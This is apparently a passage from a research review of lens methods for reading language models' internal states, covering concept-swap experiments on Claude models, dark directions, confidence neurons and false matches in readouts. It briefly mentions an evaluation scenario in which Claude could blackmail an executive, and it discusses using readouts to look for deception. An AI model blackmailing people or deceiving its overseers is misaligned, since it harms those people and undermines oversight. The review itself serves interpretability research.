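Another example is relevant to the dispute over English words in multilingual tasks. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle-layer readouts. Exchanging the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). In this case, later layers depended on directions labelled with English words, which the multilingual experiments had not shown. But if the model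 has a language-neutral concept whose vector lies close to "big", the exchange would alter that vector too. Exchanging the Chinese word directions at the same layers would help to show whether the English ones have a special role.

The larger test used 50 two-step factual questions, and each replacement concept was chosen at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

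The researchers compared exchanges of the intermediate concept with exchanges of the answer, starting at different depths. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against one possible explanation for these successes, that the direction for "ant" already contains some "6" and the exchange inserts the answer directly. If that were so, both kinds of exchange should have worked at the same depth.

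The order in which words appear in the readout also fits a step-by-step calculation. When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top word in the readout was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later, then 49 in the final layers. In separate patching experiments, the computation depended on these values at the same depths.

Gurnee and colleagues then split the representation of an intermediate concept, as they had for naming. To get this representation, they averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part, now with up to 25 word directions, usually accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. The table compares the results for 90 two-step questions with those for naming.

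| What the experiment exchanges | Naming: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with word coordinates held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The remainder, the part of the representation that matches no word, changed more than a quarter of the answers on two-step questions. Holding the word coordinates fixed reduced this to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through word directions at a later stage. This also means that some component of the model must convert the remainder into the part that matches words. The information seems to pass through word directions on its way to the answer, but it also takes other forms.

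Holding the coordinates fixed blocks that route, but it also keeps the original concept in place. If the remainder now encodes France while the word coordinates still encode China, later layers receive conflicting information. From the 6% figure, we can conclude that the word coordinates usually override the remainder when the two conflict. The remainder might have more effect if both concepts were removed from the word coordinates.

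### One direction in several tasks

If "France" is a concept that the model can use in its reasoning, the same direction should work for any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They made the same swap in every prompt, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Anthropic's summary of the research adds currency to the facts that the model can recall from a single representation of France.

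A test with passages of text includes currency directly. After the model had read a passage in Spanish, the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. A request for a famous author in the passage's language then produced Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and a request for the pre-euro currency produced the franc instead of the peseta. (The same exchange did not stop the model from continuing the passage in fluent Spanish.)

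How often these exchanges succeed depends heavily on the kind of concept. The main test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 exchanges per question. Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded, and doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. At the original size, country exchanges succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, month exchanges sometimes, animal exchanges rarely, and number-word exchanges never.

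Exchanges tended to fail where the original concept's direction was only weakly present in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the failures with number words: the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens. The result for countries therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other concepts.

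The model's weights provide some independent evidence that many components can use word directions. Through the middle range of layers, the next layer's multilayer perceptron responded increasingly strongly to word directions, reaching about ten times its response to random vectors of the same length. The researchers also disabled the 1% of attention heads in this range that best copied word directions from one position to another. This reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Disabling an equal number of random heads did not reduce the reports.

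One result from the same measurements is evidence against treating the words as the exact units. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks hidden states into many feature directions that need not correspond to tokens. In the early part of the middle range, the features most closely aligned with the J-space drew an even stronger response than the word directions did. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, and that single-token directions only approximate those directions. If so, "spider" is a good but incomplete description of what the model uses.

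### How much of this the method guarantees

The Jacobian lens selects directions by their average effect on output, so some of the findings follow almost by definition. For example, adding the direction for "rugby" should usually make "rugby" more likely. The contrast between 59% and 5% in the naming experiment is partly circular for the same reason. The experiment splits a concept into a part made of directions that affect the model's output and a remainder, then tests both parts by the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship with verbal report is expected from the way the lens is constructed.

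Later layers must apply the right operation to the new concept for exchanging "spider" for "ant" to produce 6, or for one change to "France" to correct the capital, language and continent together. The definition does not guarantee that they will.

The best evidence that a word direction can do more than promote its word comes from an experiment in which removing the direction made the model output the word more often. Each prompt implied a concept without naming it. For example, one mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers removed the implied concept's direction at one of two depths, in 63 cases that the model normally got right.

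Removing the "France" direction in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the direction prepares the word for output. Removing it in the early middle layers had almost no effect on naming, but the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. Removing the direction of another concept from the same category, by an equal amount, had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use the "France" direction in the early middle layers to work out what not to say.

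### Which effects survive averaging

The averaging introduces a selection of its own. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians that went into it, and they illustrate this with four open models. They then work out which directions the average favours. For a direction v of length 1, the size of its average effect is a product of three factors:

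‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ is high if the effect points the same way at successive later positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is high if the effect points the same way in different contexts.

Suppose that a change along one direction raises a coordinate of the final state by 1 in every context, while a change along a second direction raises it by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The second direction's effect is three times as large in each context, but its average effect and context coherence are both zero, so the lens would retain only the first direction.

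The Jacobian lens thus favours content that the model treats in the same way over a long stretch of text and across many texts. This is likely to include a document's topic, but not grammatical information that changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain why the lens picks up a subject that a model is told to concentrate on while it does something else, since the subject stays the same from token to token. The exchange experiments establish that some word directions are important to the computation, but for the same reason the lens could miss equally important directions whose effects depend on context.

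None of the three factors depends on how much hidden states vary along a direction, so a direction the lens selects can explain almost none of the variance or almost all of it. The J-space's small share of the variance therefore does not count against the causal results.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated from three hidden variables. They varied how long each variable kept its value, which mainly affected a; how quickly it moved through its possible values, which mainly affected ρ_τ; and whether another signal reversed its meaning, which mainly affected ρ_c. The lens almost always ranked the three variables in the predicted order. The decomposition into three factors is exact for any model, but the experiments do not show how much context-dependent content the lens misses in a large language model.

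### Near-term words and a test on an open model

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a different interpretation, in which the readout is approximately a forecast of what the model will say. Let f(h) be the average of the final hidden states at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the middle state h. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

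E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression of f(h) on h. On this account, measuring the average effect of changing h on f(h) gives the same matrix as fitting a linear prediction of f(h) from h.

Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. Without a Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the least-squares slope can differ. If f(h) = h³ and h is a single number with a standard normal distribution, both slopes are 3. If h is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6. Yan and colleagues include a correction term for this difference. In the open model Qwen3-8B, they find that this error and the error from using a straight line both shrink towards the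 output, and they suggest this is why early readouts are poor.

If the forecast interpretation were exactly right, "spider" in a readout would mean only that similar states tend to come before final states that favour "spider". The exchange experiments do not depend on whether this interpretation is right, because researchers change the direction and observe what happens.

Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average and found that a small fraction dominated it. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or its near neighbours. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The phrase "present and future outputs" therefore suggests a more even spread than the lens has in practice, and much of what the lens measures concerns the next few words.

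They tested the consequences on Qwen3-8B with the same six kinds of task. They counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The table shows the average count per prompt for different versions of the lens.

| Position pairs included | All six tasks | Two-step questions | Order of operations | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 40.1 |
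| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 48.4 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 33.6 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 30.4 |

Keeping only the strongest fifth of the pairs improved the overall result but not the result for two-step questions, where effects on later positions alone were enough. For arithmetic, effects on the same position were enough, and leaving them out halved the count. So neither account of the lens, as a forecast of the next word or as a store of content for later, fits all the tasks.

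These counts show that the Jacobian lens can recover intermediate concepts from a model other than Claude, although Yan and colleagues do not compare them with counts for unrelated words and describe their work as still in progress. *J-Space* also works through a small Jacobian-lens example on an open model. Neither tests whether the concepts affect the model's output. Anthropic's researchers obtained the exchange results on Anthropic's own models, but they have released their code and prompts, so other researchers can run the "spider" and "France" exchanges on models such as Qwen3-8B. A success there would show that Claude is not the only model that uses word directions.

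## Information and computation that no word in the readout names

Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that later layers use some word directions, but it does not show what else they use. A readout can lack a word for something the model uses because the lens reads the wrong directions, the model's vocabulary has no token for it, or the model uses it in a form unrelated to word directions. Only the third reason counts against the claim that a layer uses human vocabulary.

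### Grammar and line length without their labels

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether a property's name appears in the readout when a model uses that property. Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two questions before the same short passage. One asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the next word, which required it to respect a property such as tense without naming it. The other asked it to name the property. The researchers then applied the Jacobian lens to every token of the passage and checked whether the property's name was among the top ten tokens. Because the passage was identical both times, any difference in its readouts came from the question.

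When a passage called for an adjective, the model supplied "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. Words for adjectives did appear, at three positions, when the model was asked which part of speech came next. Similarly, "past" never appeared while the model continued a story in the past tense, but it did when the model was asked when the events took place. Results were similar for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions.

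A further experiment measured such properties without relying on the lens. For programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, the researchers took the average difference between states on texts with and without the property, then removed the part that lay in the J-space. A real past-tense sentence raised this measure of tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the readout. An instruction to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the readout but barely changed the measure. The word "past" and the model's encoding of a past-tense sentence can therefore each be present without the other.

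Line length is a clearer example of information the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal width and had it continue the text, state the width, or give the first letter of the width spelled out as a word.

| Task | Number tokens in the readouts | Answer | After exchanging numbers in the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | line break at about the right column | no change |
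| State the width | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

Results across eleven passages were similar. The model cannot break a line in the right place without some estimate of its length, so it must hold that estimate in another form. Neither the lens nor the vocabulary can easily be at fault, because the same lens finds the same number tokens when the question calls for them. (The failed exchange adds little to this. If a state contains almost none of either number's direction, there is almost nothing to exchange.)

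The earlier swap of "Spanish" for "French" avoids that problem, because "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task. After the swap, the model still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, so it did not depend on the readable word "Spanish" for that task.

### Features that match no word

Tense and line length might be exceptions. To estimate how much of a model's content lies outside the word directions, Gurnee and colleagues examined the large dictionary of features a sparse autoencoder had learned. They projected each feature's direction through the Jacobian lens, which gave one score per token, and measured the excess kurtosis of the scores. Excess kurtosis is close to zero when the scores follow a bell curve and high when a few tokens score far above the rest.

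A feature for numeric limits scored 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were forms of "limit", including "lím", and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". Other features scored highly only because they make the model more likely to output a particular token next. To filter these out, the researchers excluded features whose top ten tokens included the actual next token more than 10% of the time. The share of the whole dictionary that still passed their threshold peaked at about 15%.

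Most of the low-scoring features concerned syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the loop variable in code that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. All three scored 0.5 or less, and their top tokens were unrelated to what they responded to.

The 15% figure depends on the threshold and counts a rare feature the same as a common one. The feature for the first digit of a page range could be a well-defined concept that scores low because no token names it. A missing word is a less likely explanation for the headings feature's low score, since "heading" and "section" are ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that autoencoders divide up a model's representations imperfectly, so one feature may combine content from inside and outside the J-space. The analysis makes it likely that much of the dictionary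 does not correspond to single words. It does not imply that all of the dictionary is impossible to describe, since the researchers could describe the features in English.

### What the model can do without its strongest word directions

Features outside the J-space could be numerous and still unimportant, so a more direct test is to remove the word directions and see what the model can still do. At each token position, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active word directions and removed the hidden state's component along each. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered progressively wider ranges of layers. They kept the direction for any token among the ten most likely outputs of an untreated run, so that the model could still output the words it was about to produce.

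Heavy removal reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but changed its predictions on ordinary text much less. The larger comparison covered fourteen tasks and used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reference.

| Tasks | Score after removing word directions |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical | at or near the normal score, even with heavy removal |
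| Two-step questions, translation, summarising, analogies, trivia, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing a sonnet | well below that of an untreated Haiku 4.5 |
| School mathematics with written working | much less affected than the same problems answered directly |

The mathematics result fits the idea that the model needs word directions for intermediate steps it has not written down. Once a step is in the text, the model can read it there and no longer has to hold it internally.

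The tasks that the model can still do after the treatment are weaker evidence of computation without words than they first appear. In a sentiment task, "positive" is itself a likely output, so the treatment spares it, and that may be the only word direction the task needs. The treatment also removes only ten directions, though about 25 are typically active. The experiment therefore tests whether the model depends on strongly active words that are not likely outputs, and for classification and extraction it apparently does not.

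Some of the difference may also come from the form of the answer. A translation or a sonnet has many tokens, so small errors can accumulate. Length does not explain the trivia result, since those answers are short. Performance on multiple-choice questions held up, even though they also require factual knowledge. Since the prompt already contains their answers, this suggests that recognising a fact depends less on word directions than producing it does.

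On ordinary text, the predictions that changed most depended on unstated information about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuations became more generic.

Both kinds of processing can occur in a single calculation. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers split Sonnet 4.5's states into word directions and remainders, then traced how each influenced the next. The word "doubled" appeared between the intermediate results 21 and 42, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. No comparable word appeared for the first addition, and swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Most of the influence on the answer passed through the remainders.

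Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model adds 4 and 17 outside the J-space. But they made these exchanges only in the upper half of the layers. If the model had already added the numbers by then, the exchanges came too late to affect the sum, even if the numbers had been in the J-space earlier. Starting the exchanges at the first readable layers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

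### Directions that the output matrix barely amplifies

The logit lens has a blind spot that follows from its arithmetic. Any unembedding matrix has a singular value decomposition, which gives a set of perpendicular directions v_i in hidden-state space, each with its own gain σ_i. The logits for a state h are then

W_U h = Σ σ_i (v_i · h) u_i

where each u_i is a fixed pattern of scores over the tokens, scaled to length 1. If σ_i is nearly zero, the component of h along v_i hardly changes any logit. But the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons in later layers do not read the state through W_U. They have their own matrices, which may amplify v_i strongly.

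Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, looked for information in this blind spot in Meta's Llama-2 models. He called the 5% of directions with the smallest gains "dark", after dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 256 of the 5,120 directions are dark. Some attention heads and perceptrons had weights well suited to writing in these directions.

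To test whether the model uses what its perceptrons write, Cancedda filtered the output of one perceptron at a time, first keeping only the directions with the largest gains and then gradually adding the rest. For the perceptron in layer 3, the model's predictions stayed poor until the filter let through the last 5% of directions. This suggests that the directions most visible in the logits were not the most important.

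The dark signal turned out to control attention. A head's attention weights over the current and earlier positions must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Models learn to attend to the marker at the start of the text, which is then called an attention sink. In Llama-2-13B, the layer-3 perceptron adds a very large, almost entirely dark vector to the marker's state, and heads use this vector to find the sink. The last few layers replace this vector with a prediction.

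Cancedda tested this explanation by swapping the filtered parts of states between different texts. The start marker's state is the same in every text, so the swap changed every position except the sink. Restoring the dark directions then no longer brought a sudden improvement, but it did when he filtered only the start marker. With the sink preserved, he could remove another quarter of the directions after layer 12, and the model's perplexity rose only from about 12 to 15.

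He originally thought that models might use dark directions to carry long-range information about a text without affecting the prediction of the next word. The main use he found was much more mechanical. Other heavily attended tokens also had large dark components, but these pointed in different directions from the start marker's, and their purpose remains unclear. The readout therefore does have a blind spot, but these experiments don't show that it hides concepts such as "spider".

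A related mechanism adjusts a model's confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons, the individual units of a multilayer perceptron, in the last layer of several models. Some had large output weights but hardly favoured any token over another. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons wrote almost entirely to about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the output matrix shrinks to almost nothing.

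Coordinates that no token uses affect the output through the final normalisation, which shrinks the other coordinates when one is very large. In the toy model with a third coordinate that no token uses, changing the state from (1, −2, 0) to (1, −2, 11) lowers the probability of "dog" from 66% to 33%. The prediction becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens does not change.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activity at its average, with and without letting the normalisation respond. Letting it respond made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six of the suspected confidence neurons. In some cases, only a small part of the neuron's effect remained without that response. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. On text that repeated itself, the confidence neurons lowered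 the model's confidence, which limits the penalty for being confidently wrong.

In a study of word senses, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) report that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) traced a compression of middle-layer states to extremely large activations and linked both to attention sinks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in calibrating predictions, which may be why including it sometimes made their readouts noisier.

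A better lens could remove part of the blind spot. The Jacobian lens applies J_ℓ before W_U, so it can detect a dark direction if later layers consistently turn it into words. But an attention sink and a confidence adjustment are computations that do not stand for any particular word, so even an improved lens could not translate them into words. The confidence adjustment changes a readout's probabilities, but someone who looks only at the ranked tokens will miss it.

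### Concepts with names longer than one token

Other gaps arise because some concepts have no single token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", if at all. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, the entries nearest to "blackmail" were "black" and "ext", which probably came from "extortion". Similarly, "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot".

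Gurnee and colleagues developed the template lens to give such words directions of their own. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of these passages and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state for the word w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ describes how the states vary. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the influence of directions in which states vary widely for every word. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output w from other contexts.

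The researchers compared the two lenses on 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts had names of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens found single-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply for longer names. The template lens succeeded about equally often at every length. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model normally answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", but swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not. Evidently, the model used a representation of the composer as a whole, and the Jacobian lens missed such concepts because its list of names contained only single tokens.

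The template lens also has faults. It sometimes returns the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and it ranks a few irrelevant words highly for many texts. Someone must also choose its vocabulary in advance.

A list of single words also leaves out how the words fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active in a state, but the readout wouldn't show that the eight belongs to the legs. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could produce the same list. Gurnee and colleagues tried to recover some of this structure by training a model to describe hidden states with short phrases. For a program with a bug, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which relates an action to the circumstances that make it a mistake.

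The phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's states on average, after the researchers rescaled the states so that directions with little variation counted as much as directions with a lot. They measured the J-space's share without rescaling, so the two figures are not comparable. But examples like the bug suggest that word lists miss some content because only a phrase can express it.

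### Two senses of one word

Even a word with its own token can be ambiguous. "Mouse" is the same token whether it means an animal or a computer device, so a readout containing "mouse" doesn't show which is meant unless nearby words such as "cheese" or "keyboard" make it clear.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) examined ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They placed each word in two contexts, for example "the cat chased the mouse" and "the batteries in my wireless mouse". At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two hidden states and the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions from the logit lens. They tested each model on at least 156 pairs with unrelated senses, such as "bear", and at least 86 with senses that had drifted apart,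 such as "cloud".

In all three models, the two states were farthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again towards the end. Their predictions, however, differed most in the final layers. States can be close while their predictions differ if they share a large component. In the three-coordinate toy model, (1, 0, 20) and (0, 1, 20) have a cosine of 0.998, but the top token is "dog" for one and "run" for the other.

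The logit lens does better here than comparing whole states by cosine similarity, which nearly hides the difference between them and makes them appear to converge. The lens shows that difference as two sets of likely next words. It doesn't name the two senses because the vocabulary has no names for them.

The result is partly due to how Scott and colleagues chose their pairs. They kept only pairs whose next-token predictions differed by more than a set amount, which guaranteed some divergence at the output. They also copied states between contexts and found that late-layer states determined the output. This is not very surprising, because copying a state just before the output step also copies its prediction.

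Another problem is that one of the sentence pairs for this experiment, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", differs only after "bank". In these models, the state at a word depends only on the text up to that word, so the state at "bank" is identical in both sentences and exchanging it could not change anything. A test of this pair has to use a later position. The "mouse" sentences are more suitable because the clues come before "mouse".

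### Image patches

Word lists may be even less suited to images. A vision-language model divides an image into patches, encodes each as a vector and passes the vectors to a language model alongside the text. A lens can therefore project each patch's hidden state onto the vocabulary, but few tokens describe the exact shapes or textures in a patch.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that these models push image states too far towards the directions typical of text. They computed the principal components of a set of caption vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Image states in the early and middle layers overlapped heavily with the space spanned by these directions, but the overlap dropped considerably when the researchers left out the top few directions.

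They then trained linear probes to recognise 80 kinds of object from the image states. The probes did better at every layer after the researchers removed the top text directions. Removing a direction cannot add information, and a linear probe could in principle learn to ignore it. The improvement suggests that most of the information about objects lies in other directions, and that the text directions make it harder for a probe to find.

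The same removal made the models' captions more accurate. On one test, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 35% to 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53% to 46% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, although LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. If the text-like part carried most of the models' information about an image, removing some of it should have made the captions worse.

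Saini and colleagues used principal components and probes, not vocabulary readouts, so they did not directly test what a lens would show. But their results are a reason to be cautious about readable words at image patches. Such a word could come from the part of the state that resembles text in general, while the details of the image lie in directions that match no token. The study does not establish whether the vocabulary lacks words for visual details or the model processes images without using words.

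Another way to label a patch, which Gurnee and colleagues mention among earlier work, is to compare it with states that the model produced while reading words in context. This method uses many occurrences of a word instead of one fixed direction per token, so it could in principle also separate the two senses of "mouse". It would still describe an image only by its resemblance to text.

### The unreadable first third

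The largest gap in the readouts is the first third of the network, where even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain no information that the model could put into words, or contain such information in a form that the lens cannot decode.

The experiment with mixed country names shows that the lens is at least partly at fault. At one end of the range, the model received the ordinary, unmixed vector for one country, so the state in the very first layers must encode that country. Yet neither country's name ranked highly in the lens readout of those layers. The names began to appear a few layers later for unmixed inputs, and only around layer 38 on the scale of 100 for the most ambiguous ones.

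One possible reason is that the Jacobian lens's word directions lie close to a small subspace in the early layers, so the lens has few independent directions to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. Early components whose effects depend strongly on context would also cancel out in the lens's average.

It is harder to establish whether early layers also contain inferred words, such as "spider". The arithmetic problem provides some evidence that they do not. The researchers averaged states over many problems with the same intermediate value and used the differences between these averages to change 21 into another number. This method does not use word directions, so the lens's inability to read early layers should not affect it. Making the change around layer 71 altered Opus 4.5's answer, but making it earlier had no effect, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the number in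 the early layers.

That is one type of problem, and a result that takes several steps to compute would probably form late. Simpler inferences might form sooner. The same kind of patching, applied to one-step associations layer by layer from the start of the network, could show whether any inferred concept affects the answer before the lens can read it.

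## When a readable word is not evidence: chance matches, selection and overwritten answers

A word that appears in a readout is sometimes as poor a guide to what a layer contains as a word that is missing. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but the one who found "steward" was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

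The doubt was justified. "Steward" could be the start of "stewardess", which would suggest a stereotype about women's jobs, or it could appear because pilots and stewards both work on aircraft. And when nearly everyone finds something interesting, it also matters how often a readout with no relevant content would look interesting.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Suppose a model has 128,000 tokens, about as many as Llama 3, and a reader inspects the top ten tokens at 60 layers and 20 positions. That makes 1,200 lists. The reader is looking for signs of deception and would accept any of 50 words. If the lens ranked tokens at random, the expected number of matches would be

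1,200 × 10 × 50 / 128,000 ≈ 4.7

The chance of at least one match would be about 99%. The reader could truthfully report that "lie" and "trick" appeared in the middle layers, even though the readout was pure noise.

The number falls quickly when the reader fixes more of the choices before looking.

| Fixed in advance | Expected matches |
|---|---|
| A list of 50 words | 4.7 |
| The list and the position | 0.23 |
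| The list, the position and the layer | 0.004 |
| A single word | 0.09 |
| The word and the position | 0.005 |
| The word, the position and the layer | 0.00008 |

Fixing the word and the position in advance is usually enough to rule out chance if there are many prompts. Over 50 prompts, each with its own word, chance would produce about 0.23 matches, so even five matches would need another explanation. A looser rule needs more care because chance satisfies it more often. In a model of this size, random ranking would satisfy the top-100 rule from *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, which checks two positions, for about 9% of questions.

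Real readouts are not random draws, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their lists overlap. If the layers in each block of ten share the same list, the expected number of matches is still 4.7, but the chance of seeing any match falls from 99% to 37%, because there are now only 120 separate lists. Any match then appears at ten layers in a row, so a word that persists through many layers looks much better supported than it is.

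Lenses also favour some tokens regardless of the text, as the frequent words in early tuned-lens readouts showed. If a lens took all its entries from 5,000 favoured tokens, and 20 of the reader's 50 words were among them, the expected number of matches would be 48. If none of the reader's words were among them, the expected number would be zero. The simple calculation can therefore be far too low or too high, so researchers have to measure the false-match rate on their own model and lens.

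### What the reader adds

The calculation assumes that the reader fixed the list of words before seeing the readout, but readers often decide what counts as a match only afterward.

Readers may skip entries that make no sense. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, notes that logit-lens lists often include word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens. If half the vocabulary consists of such entries and a reader skips them until they have ten real words, the expected number of matches doubles to 9.4.

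Interpreting a loose group of words after seeing them has a larger effect. Given "ice", "white" and "bear", a reader might say the model is representing the Arctic, though "winter" or "zoo" would fit some of the same words. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts a reader might recognise, each with 50 associated words. If the words were ranked at random, about eight of the 1,200 lists would contain at least two words for the same concept.

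Such groups are even more common with real tokens, because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A random direction that points towards "poison" will probably also point towards "toxic". A list of related words can therefore come from how the token vectors are arranged, regardless of what the hidden state encodes.

Belrose and colleagues measured this effect in a small Pythia model. They split the attention heads' output matrices into separate directions, decoded each direction into a list of tokens, and had a language model score how interpretable the list was. Most directions scored no better than those from randomly generated matrices, but a minority scored much higher. The tuned lens gave higher scores than the logit lens even on the random matrices, so a comparison without this baseline would have greatly exaggerated the tuned lens's advantage.

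Human judges need the same comparison. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied vectors that made a model behave in a risky or a cautious way. The researchers judged by hand whether the top ten logit-lens tokens at layers 20 to 29 related to risk or safety. Many did, though the paper reports that vectors for other tasks did not look interpretable. Mixing in token lists from random vectors, without telling the judges which lists were which, would show how much the judgments depended on knowing what to look for.

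### Control tasks and their equivalent for readouts

The argument for these controls comes from work on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech has found them in the hidden states or has learned the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, this probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

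On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a small neural network predicted real parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy and random tags with 92.8%. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 4.5 points for the network and 26 for the linear probe. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second, but lower selectivity.

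The logit lens cannot memorise labels, but a reader who decides which words count after seeing the readouts is just as flexible as a trained probe. The equivalent control is to shuffle the concepts among the prompts. Suppose a reader judges that 40 of 50 readouts match the intended concept, but that 25 of 50 also match a concept taken from another prompt. The 80% match rate is then much weaker evidence than it would be if shuffled concepts rarely matched.

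*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects that Hewitt and Liang's random task is too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes. The choice of shuffled concepts can make a readout control unrealistic in a similar way. A list of insects obviously does not match "France", so the readout for "spider" should be paired with another animal instead.

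*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when they read a model with random weights. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. Similarly, a false-match rate measured for readouts of one model may not apply to another.

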